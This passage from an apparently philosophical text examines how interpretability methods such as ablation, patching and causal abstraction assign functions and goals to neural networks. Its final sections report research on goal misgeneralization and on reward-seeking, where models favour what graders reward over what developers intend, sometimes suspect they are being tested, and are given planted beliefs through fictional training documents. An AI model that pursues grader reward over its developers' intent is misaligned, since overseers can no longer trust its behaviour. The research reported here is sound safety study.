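In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari game console. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate every transistor accurately enough to run the original games.

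Computer science students learn that such a processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers to a circuit that can add or subtract them. That circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. This explanation is a functional analysis with several levels, and a successful method should lead to something like it.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behavior. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the system could still draw the game's first frame.

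| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| Only one | 186 |

(The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the last group includes some Donkey Kong transistors, because the transistors perform simple operations that many programs use. Suppose Donkey Kong adds 100 and 60 as it starts. In binary, this involves carrying a one into the column for 128s. If the other two games add only small numbers as they start, a transistor fault that lost this carry would stop only Donkey Kong. But the same fault would also cause an error in a tax program that added 100 and 60. The transistor's function is to help carry the one, whichever program is running.

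Removing a part can therefore show that a capacity depends on it without showing the part's function. Clause (a) of Cummins's definition requires a function to be something the part can do, and being necessary for the game Donkey Kong to run is not something a transistor does.

The result also depends on how we disable a part. In freezing weather, the room heats up toward 40°C if the thermostat's contact sticks shut, but cools toward freezing if someone takes the contact out. Both faults show that the temperature depends on the contact, but someone who saw only one might guess wrongly at what the contact does. A part may still have a function even if disabling it has no effect. The 1,565 transistors that made no difference might matter later in a game, or in a program that nobody tried.

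Recording the transistors without disturbing them was no more helpful. How often some of them switched on varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to light. Jonas and Kording knew that their example transistors had nothing directly to do with brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, such as one addition, during the experiment. They also point out that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. A device's origin can therefore help, because knowing what designers usually build suggests good guesses about what its parts do. But we can test a guess using only the chip, by feeding two numbers into the suspected adder and checking whether it outputs their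 sum.

### Ablation and patching

Trained networks are in some ways ideal for such experiments, because researchers can record the activity of every part, run the same input twice, and set any part to any value.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes or silences a part. Setting the part's output to zero can distort what later parts compute, because zero may be a very unusual value for that output. Suppose a part outputs 9 when a sentence is about Mary and 11 when it is about John, and a later part subtracts 10 and responds to the sign of the result. If we set the output to zero, the later part gets −10, a far stronger signal for Mary than any real sentence produces. If we set it to its average, 10, the later part gets 0, which favors neither name. Replacing the output with its average is called *mean ablation*, and it removes the information that varies between sentences while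 keeping the rest.

*Activation patching* replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input:

1. Run the network on one sentence and save the part's activity.
2. Run it on a second sentence, but replace the part's activity with the saved activity, and let everything that depends on it change accordingly.
3. See whether the output moves toward the one that the first sentence produced.

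Similarly, the lamp next to the thermostat's strip made the strip behave as it would in a warmer room while the room stayed cool. The heater's response showed what the strip controls.

These experiments correspond quite closely to the elements of a functional analysis:

| In a functional analysis | In a network | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The capacity to explain | Something the whole network can do, such as finishing a sentence correctly | Measure how often it succeeds |
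| A simpler capacity of a part | An operation such as copying a name | Vary the part's input and record its output |
| The part's contribution | The difference this operation makes to the network's output | Ablate or patch the part |
| Organization | Which parts pass information to which others | Patch only the connection between two parts |

### A circuit for finishing sentences

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods on GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*, which move information from one word's position in the text to another's. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than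 the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

A person could find the answer by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this:

- *Duplicate token heads* detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name, and pass on the position of the first "John".
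- *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* work together to produce the same information in another way.
- *S-inhibition heads* carry this information to the end of the sentence. ("S" stands for the subject, John.)
- *Name mover heads* copy a name into the output. Because of the S-inhibition heads, they mostly copy "Mary".
- *Negative name mover heads* do the opposite, lowering the score of the name they find.
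- *Backup name mover heads* copy the name if the usual name movers stop working.

The researchers worked backward from the output, using patching to find the heads that directly affected the two names' scores, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They also calculated what each of the three name movers would produce if it took in only a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95 percent of cases, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. The microprocessor study had no such evidence of what a part could do by itself.

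The circuit also shows that a part's function depends on which capacity we are explaining. Earlier researchers found that induction heads continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned Harry Potter and the word "Harry" comes up again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely. In the name task, their output instead helps mark the position of a repeated name. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, so they have no function in an analysis of how the model chooses "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident, which would reduce the penalty for its mistakes. If so, they may have a function in an analysis of how the model keeps its prediction errors small.

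Wang and colleagues then tested the analysis as a whole. When they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the difference between the two names' scores was still 87 percent of the original. Every head in the circuit had some effect, though a few had an effect of only about 1 percent, and some had an effect only after the researchers had removed other heads.

The hardest test was to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, both should get worse by about the same amount. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when the researchers searched for the combinations that would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps as large as 3.09, close to the original difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore leaves out something that affects the model's answer.

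The analysis led to a successful prediction. If the model works by excluding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent without it. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing about the circuit.

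*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower success rate for the same model on this task, 79.7 percent. One possible reason is that ranking the right name above one other name is easier than ranking it above every other word. Wang and colleagues found that the average probability of the right name was only 49 percent. The choice of measure can affect which parts have functions. A head that made "Mary" and "John" more likely by the same amount would help the model produce a name, but not choose between the two.

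### Parts that take over

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. To their surprise, the difference in scores fell by only 5 percent, because other heads had taken over their role. They named the eight with the largest effect the backup name movers. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the "Hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

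Because of self-repair, ablation can understate what a part does, just as removing the left kidney would understate its role because the right one compensates. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. Removing both would make the model fail, but a researcher who removed only one at a time would see no change and might conclude that neither does anything.

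Patching can avoid this problem. Researchers can change what a head sends directly to the output while holding the other heads fixed, so those heads cannot compensate. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way before they tried removing them.

On Cummins's definition, a backup head can have a function while the usual name movers are working, as a fire sprinkler can when there is no fire. But it has this function relative to an analysis of how the model finds the right name after losing some of its parts. In an analysis of the undamaged model, it may have a different function or none. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resembled name movers before the ablation, and two of the others tended to copy the wrong name.

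Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the network learns not to depend too much on any of them. If they are right, the model's history explains why it has backup heads, and researchers should expect similar heads in other models trained with dropout. But Wang and colleagues discovered the heads and their role by experimenting on the finished model.

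### Many analyses of one network

Several analyses may also fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check a very large number of possibilities. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the network to see which one it uses.

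This network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within it that could each do the task alone. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two algorithms and searched the network for neurons that matched the steps. Both algorithms fit perfectly, and there were 159 ways to fit them.

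The ambiguity arises partly because a neuron can produce a range of values, while a logic gate can produce only two. Suppose a neuron's output is 0 when neither input is true, 0.5 when one is true, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any value above 0.25 as "true", but an AND gate if we count only values above 0.75.

The number of interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers had five neurons each instead of two, the median rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but think anyone who believes this should explain why the problem would disappear.

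Some of these rival analyses threaten Cummins's account less than their number suggests. A circuit may be able to do a task alone even if the whole network does not do it that way. In the model with two identical circuits, either could do the task alone, but an explanation of the undamaged model has to mention both. Similarly, someone who describes the neuron's three values does not have to choose between AND and OR, and an experiment can show how the next neurons respond to each value.

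The remaining rival analyses are more troubling, because whether a part contributes to a given capacity is supposed to be a matter of fact. They all concern the same capacity of the same network, so researchers' differing interests cannot explain why they differ. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might accept several analyses if they are all useful, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. Otherwise we need stricter tests, which might also require an analysis to account for the parts it leaves out. Researchers can try any intervention whose effect two analyses disagree about, and analyses that agreed about the effect of every possible intervention would hardly disagree about what the parts do.

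### Fitting any algorithm to any network

In *causal abstraction*, researchers write down an algorithm and look for a map from a neural network's states to the algorithm's steps. The algorithm fits if changing a step has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually use *linear* maps, which match a step to a weighted combination of neurons instead of a single one.

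Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between network and algorithm can be as complicated as we like, then under a few conditions any algorithm for a task fits any network that can do the task. These conditions include that every layer of the network preserves all the information in the input, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

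Sutter and colleagues went beyond their theorem by experimenting on language models. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm checks whether the first or second person named is the giver, then outputs the other name. With a complicated map, this algorithm perfectly fit models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also fit small trained models that cannot do the task, though not quite as well. With linear maps, the fit was close to perfect only after training.

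This is possible because the map itself can perform the computation. Suppose a network scrambles each sentence into a different list of numbers, so no information is lost. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the sentence from the numbers and compute who gave away the mango. It can then find another list of numbers that makes the network output whichever name the algorithm requires.

Cummins's definition excludes the most extreme of these cases, because a model with random weights cannot finish the sentences correctly and so has no such capacity to explain. The theorem is harder to dismiss, because it concerns networks that can do the task. If an algorithm counts as a correct analysis whenever some map makes it fit, then every rival analysis is correct. This would strengthen the complaint that Cummins's definition admits too many functions, because the complaint would apply even after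 we had chosen a capacity. Supporters of Cummins can answer that a function has to be something the part itself can do. If the map works out who gave away the mango, we should not credit the network's parts with that capacity.

### Predicting what happens next

It may be hard to recognize when a map does too much of the computation itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest judging an analysis by whether it predicts what the system will do in new situations. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that can be fitted to it by some map. Even a contrived map could in principle be used to control the network. But they argue that a claim that a network implements an algorithm in this sense can be true without explaining much.

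Their main example is a test psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. In one version, the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Suppose a child succeeds with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child uses this algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A contrived map that fits the child's responses to shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect anything about arrows.

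Geiger and others had already found that this algorithm fits a neural network trained on the task. They could not match the algorithm's steps to groups of individual neurons, but they could match them using simple linear maps. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to help predict whether a language model would succeed at new versions of a task. One task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a new version might give the price in Turkish lira.

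This standard is useful only if researchers try new inputs. Geiger and colleagues say that Sutter and colleagues found their complicated maps strikingly difficult to learn, but this was mainly true of one algorithm, for which accuracy stayed at about 50 percent. The maps for the name task reached 100 percent, even on examples held back for testing. A stricter test would use names that never occurred in training, or a story with a different structure.

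Geiger and colleagues add that to predict how a system will respond to further training, we have to understand how it learns. This means knowing how the system would change under given conditions. That is one of its present capacities, so the account still doesn't depend on the system's history. A trained network and an accidental duplicate would change in the same way if they went through the same further training.

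### How far complete accounts have got

*AlgZoo* (Hilton 2026) describes attempts at the Alignment Research Center to understand very small networks completely. Its researchers more or less fully understand networks with up to 32 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Despite substantial effort, they failed to do the same for a network with 432 parameters, far fewer than the more than 100 million in GPT-2 small.

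The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into components and describing how the components interact, which is in effect functional analysis. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 18 months, partly because of a growing need to find out why models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

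Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that we can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because hardly any neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, made sense. Cammarata blames flaws in that model's design and reports that after ordinary improvements, at least 99 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

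If Cammarata is right, it will become much easier to guess what the parts of a network do. But researchers would still have to test these guesses, as the example of the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness shows. They need to know what effects a neuron's activity has, as well as what causes it.

### What makes an analysis adequate

Cummins doesn't require a complete account of a system. We can ascribe a function to a part if we have an analysis of just one of the system's capacities, provided that the analysis is adequate. The experiments suggest what we should look for:

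- The system really has the capacity, under conditions that the researcher states.
- Each part can do what the analysis says it does, and the researcher has checked this separately.
- Removing or patching parts, singly and in combination, changes the result as the analysis implies.
- The same method does not produce an equally good analysis of a network with random weights.
- The analysis correctly predicts what the system will do with new inputs.

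Researchers can easily forget to compare a trained network with a random one. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because even experiments that intervene on a network can produce plausible explanations of a network that has learned nothing. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

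The GPT-2 circuit meets several of these requirements, but for some combinations of removed heads it behaves very differently from the full model. Cummins's definition doesn't settle whether such an analysis is adequate. It seems better to treat adequacy as a matter of degree, as Cummins already treats explanatory interest. If an analysis had to be perfect to be adequate, the name movers would have no function relative to this one, despite strong evidence that they copy names and that the model's answer depends on this copying. If adequacy comes in degrees, we can say that the name movers have the function of copying the remaining name, relative to an analysis that accounts for 87 percent of the model's preference on these sentences. That analysis is good enough for us to predict that a repeated name may confuse the model, but not to rule out other causes of confusion.

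## Attributing goals to trained systems

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The networks still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

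An agent that only runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so counting coins is not enough to show that an agent seeks them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later agent that got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The later agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and kept moving to the right past it.

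Running to the right and running to the wall are also different goals, although they usually lead to the same behavior. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went straight through and kept going.

Training also produced a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so helps the *actor*, the component that chooses the moves, to learn. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and across 950 images the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In the level with the permeable wall, the estimates peaked just before the agent reached the wall. The reward was for the coin, but the critic's estimates favored the wall and the actor went right. The critic chooses no moves during play, so it has no function in an analysis of how the trained agent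 plays, and its high estimates don't make the wall the agent's goal.

### What the agent was trained for

On an ahistorical account, we can find the agent's goal with the test we used on the thermostat. The agent reaches the right-hand end from many positions and despite many obstacles. Moving the coin separates it from that end, where it usually is, just as the lamp next to the thermostat's strip separated two things that usually go together. The agent still goes to the end, so its goal, at least in levels like these, is to get as far right as it can.

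A historical account seems to give a different answer. Only coins earned a reward, so the purpose of the training was to get coins, and an agent that runs past one is failing. But "what it was trained for" can mean at least three things:

- what the developers wanted;
- what the reward rule paid for;
- the disposition that the rewards strengthened.

In CoinRun, the developers wanted the agent to get the coin, and the rule rewarded that. But the rewards strengthened a disposition to go right. We could say that this disposition has the function of reaching coins, because coins explain why the agent has it. We could also say that training selected for going right, because the agent did so in every successful run. Both descriptions are true of the same history. In SmartCredit, the loan-scoring network discussed earlier, even the first two meanings give different answers, because the bank wanted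 to know who would repay, but training rewarded agreement with the old assessors.

Sometimes none of the three meanings determines which goal to attribute. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The training target was always both yellow and a line, so the rewards had favored color and shape equally. Color mattered more to the agent's behavior because of how the network learns, which the record of rewards would not have revealed.

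Small changes to the training can also change the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level later found coins anywhere. A developer could describe all these agents as trained to get the coin, but only some of them pursue it.

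### Butlin's historical account of goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system needs a particular kind of history to have a goal. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency, which holds, roughly, that a system acts if it has learned to produce a certain output when it is in a certain internal state, partly because that state indicates something about the world. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, would meet it too. AlexNet learns to output "panda" when its internal activity indicates a panda, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

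AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback on each image includes the correct label. Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. After each move, DQN receives only the change in its score and the next screen, not the correct move. The next screen depends partly on the move it just made.

DQN therefore has to learn which moves lead to reward later. It estimates the total reward that will follow each action, and it adjusts each estimate toward the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with a prize worth 10, all the estimates start at 0, each adjustment closes half the gap, and the discount is 0.9.

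- The agent takes the prize. Its estimate for taking the prize rises from 0 to 5.
- In the next game it walks down the corridor. This earns nothing, but it leads to a room where the best action now has a value of 5. The estimate for walking rises from 0 to half of 0.9 × 5, which is 2.25.

Training reinforces walking down the corridor because of what it makes possible. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*. AlexNet's training lacks this sensitivity, because the label AlexNet gives one image doesn't affect which image comes next.

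The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent pursues goals, so there must be a standard by which its activity succeeds or fails.
2. For trained systems, such a standard comes from a history of learning, which preserves features of the system because of their effects.
3. The standard is a goal of the whole system, and not just a function of some part, only if the learning was sensitive to instrumental value.
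4. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to instrumental value, but supervised learning is not.
5. Therefore DQN has a goal and AlexNet does not.

The possibility of an exact copy gives a reason to doubt the second premise. Suppose a power surge fills a blank computer's memory with DQN's weights. The copy would play as well as the original, and it would recover in the same way if someone grabbed the joystick for a few seconds and left the game in an awkward position. Butlin's account implies that the copy has no goal, and Butlin accepts the same conclusion about Swampman. It also implies that a network trained by supervised learning to imitate DQN's moves has no goal, however accurate the imitation.

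Butlin considers basing agency on what goes on inside a system when it acts, but objects that this would not separate AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But they also differ in a way that doesn't depend on history. DQN's moves change its next inputs and tend to lead to high scores from many different positions, while AlexNet's labels don't steer anything toward any state. This difference also explains why DQN seems to have a goal and AlexNet does not, and it applies equally to the accidental copy and the imitator.

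I think Butlin's account is more plausible as a theory of when a system has failed. Butlin says it is not meant to describe what makes an animal's behavior goal-directed. On this account, a CoinRun agent's actions succeed if they help it get reward, so running past the coin is a failure. Most people would agree, but the account doesn't let us predict that the agent would run past the coin. The developers' purpose also gives a standard for failure, as it does for other devices.

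### How well a goal predicts behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are entitled to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Langosco and colleagues used a version of this idea to define what had gone wrong in CoinRun. From a system's path through a small grid, they calculated the probability that it was an "agent" heading for some square rather than a "device" following an arbitrary rule. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal, by going to the square where its target used to be, had a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. A system that was merely incompetent, and got stuck after starting from a new position, had a probability of about 0.07.

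MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better a hypothetical goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. The calculation has three steps:

1. Write the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.
2. For each level of competence, find the most random policy that achieves it. (A policy is a rule by which a system's inputs determine its actions.) This policy favors better options but assumes nothing else about the system.
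3. Choose the level of competence that best predicts the system's choices, and subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

For a single choice between *n* options, the score is the average of ln *p* − ln(1/*n*), where *p* is the probability the prediction gave to the option the system chose. The score is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 90 percent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.9, and its average logarithm is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. Guessing at random gives −ln 2 = −0.693. The scores are therefore:

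- a mouse that chooses the cheese 90 percent of the time: ln 2 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats
- a mouse that chooses at random: 0
- a mouse that always chooses the cheese: ln 2 = 0.693 nats

With a score of 0.368, the evidence accumulates over repeated choices. Over 20 choices, the mouse's behavior would typically be about 1,600 times as probable under the hypothesis that it is after cheese as under random choice.

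The size of the numbers in the utility function doesn't affect the score. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the predicted odds of going toward the cheese are e^(2*β*) to 1, where *β* is competence. Odds of 9 to 1 require a *β* of about 1.10. If we double both values, a *β* of 0.55 makes the same prediction. With only two outcomes, every goal that ranks cheese above no cheese gets the same score. The opposite ranking also gets this score, because *β* can be negative. A mouse that always ran away from cheese would therefore score 0.693 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could attach a minus sign to such cases.

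We can apply the score to a simplified version of CoinRun in which the agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and goes right 90 percent of the time. In training, the coin and the end of the level are both on the right, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both score 0.368. If the coin is instead on the left half the time, "reach the end" still scores 0.368, but "reach the coin" scores 0 because the agent moves toward the coin only half the time. The score can therefore separate two goals only in situations where they favor different actions. Because it uses only behavior, it would be the same for an accidental copy of the agent.

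The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. If we count a system's own actions as outcomes, anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does. Critics raise a similar problem for Cummins's definition, which they say gives functions to too many things, and the remedy is similar. We have to specify something outside the system, such as cheese, before we ask whether the system aims at it. If we leave out what the system aims at, it may seem to have hardly any goal.

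Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff, and widened the target from one square to four. The goal-directedness score for reaching the target fell as the target widened, because more policies would have reached it.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed an easier-to-compute measure of whether a policy looks more like one chosen at random or one that came from pursuing some reward. In small random environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in place, which goal-directed policies tended not to do. They also trained a classifier on the internal activity of language models, and it could distinguish models whose fine-tuning had scored one random token of each text from models whose fine-tuning had scored every token. A network's internal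 activity can therefore contain evidence of how it was trained, but this does not show what the network aims at.

### Whether the system would adapt

A score based on behavior may also be high by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They define an agent as something that would adapt if its actions came to have different effects. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

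The main example is another mouse, this one on ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way 75 percent of the time, these two probabilities would swap. A mouse that learned of the change and started trying to go left would be adapting to what its actions now led to.

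The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch the cooler on when the room got cold and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that a thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They say the same about most reinforcement learning. A policy frozen after training will not usually adapt, so the agent is the training process together with the policy.

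Including the training process makes the test depend on a system's history under only one reading of "would adapt". If we ask what policy the training *would have produced* in a different world, we are asking about the system's past, and a network that formed by accident could not pass because it has no such past. If we ask what would happen if we connected the network to a training program *now*, we are asking about a present capacity of a larger system. An accidental copy connected to the same program would adapt as the original would. Cummins could accept this second reading, since it only requires us to specify the containing system.

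In CoinRun, the goal we attribute depends on whether the system includes the training process or only the frozen agent. If we include training, the experiments with other coin positions test how the system adapts. When the coin moves around during training, the resulting agents go after coins, so the whole process seems to be directed at reward. The frozen agent keeps going right wherever the coin is. A developer deciding what to change in training needs to understand the whole process, but predicting what the finished agent will do requires understanding the agent itself.

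A policy may still adapt after its weights are frozen if it can take in new information. For example, a language model told that a command now deletes files instead of saving them can often change its plan. For such a system, Kenton and colleagues' test need not involve the training process.

### How hard a language model tries

People usually give a language model its goal in an instruction, and then want to know how fully the model pursues it. Poor results could mean that it pursues the goal half-heartedly or that it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's performance with the best it could do if it used all its relevant abilities:

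goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure a block any number of times, with a small error each time. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill allows, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A less skilled model could score higher if it used its skill more fully.

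This method depends on a functional analysis. Everitt and colleagues split each task into simpler ones, such as measuring a block or carrying out a plan, tested the model on each, and calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it combined them. The models they tested, from early 2025 and before, mostly did worse than this. They often took too few measurements to estimate each block's height well. A model's score was fairly consistent from task to task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

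These scores measure how well a model pursues the goal it was given, not whether it has other goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of other goals in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, by having it find its way to a goal square in a grid. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference to how well it did, so, unlike the CoinRun agents, it was not just favoring one direction.

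When a locked door blocked the way and the grid contained a key, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in an agent they had rewarded for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, but when there were more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

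### Goals and plans inside the network

Behavior alone may not show whether a model that goes toward a key is pursuing it or is just confused about where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the network's activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as several planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look like failures to pursue the goal may be reasonable given an imprecise map. The activity contained more about the layout and longer plans before the model reasoned about its next move, and was mostly about the next step afterward.

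But a probe may find information that the network doesn't use, just as some transistors in the microprocessor seemed to respond to brightness. On the causal-role account, a plan guides a system only if changing the plan changes what the system does. Arghal and colleagues cite studies that found signs of planning in other kinds of network, including work by Bush and colleagues in 2025 on a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. To test whether such a plan has a causal role, researchers can change the activity that encodes it without changing the puzzle, and see whether the network pushes the box in the direction the changed plan specifies.

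*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this kind about what a language model aims at, from results Anthropic published on its model Claude Fable 5. Many models learn from a *grader*, an automatic process that scores their work. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Fable 5 that represented the grader, and the model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When they suppressed the pattern, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The pattern therefore contributes to the model's capacity to earn reward, which is close to what Cummins requires of a function. This does not show that reward is the model's goal, since a student who wants to learn also benefits from knowing what the exam will cover.

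### Pleasing the grader or the developer

Højmark and colleagues studied whether models pursue what their developers intend or what their graders reward, and they call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. The two goals lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, as the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the wall did in CoinRun. Telling a model that its grader rewards something else might not work, because a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

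Instead, they changed what models believed by training them on fictional documents:

1. They generated memos, news articles and other texts in which the grader prefers one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style.
2. They generated a second set with the preferences the other way around.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set, with about 4,600 documents for each side.
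4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their code.

If the copies differ in the direction of the grader's preference, the model is favoring the grader. The documents described only what each side wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Including two sides with opposite preferences was also important because, in early trials with only one, the models tended to respond as if everyone else wanted the same thing.

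To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please. When they swapped the grader's and users' preferences, the version trained to please the grader changed how often it used a certain style by 81 percentage points. The exception was the version trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

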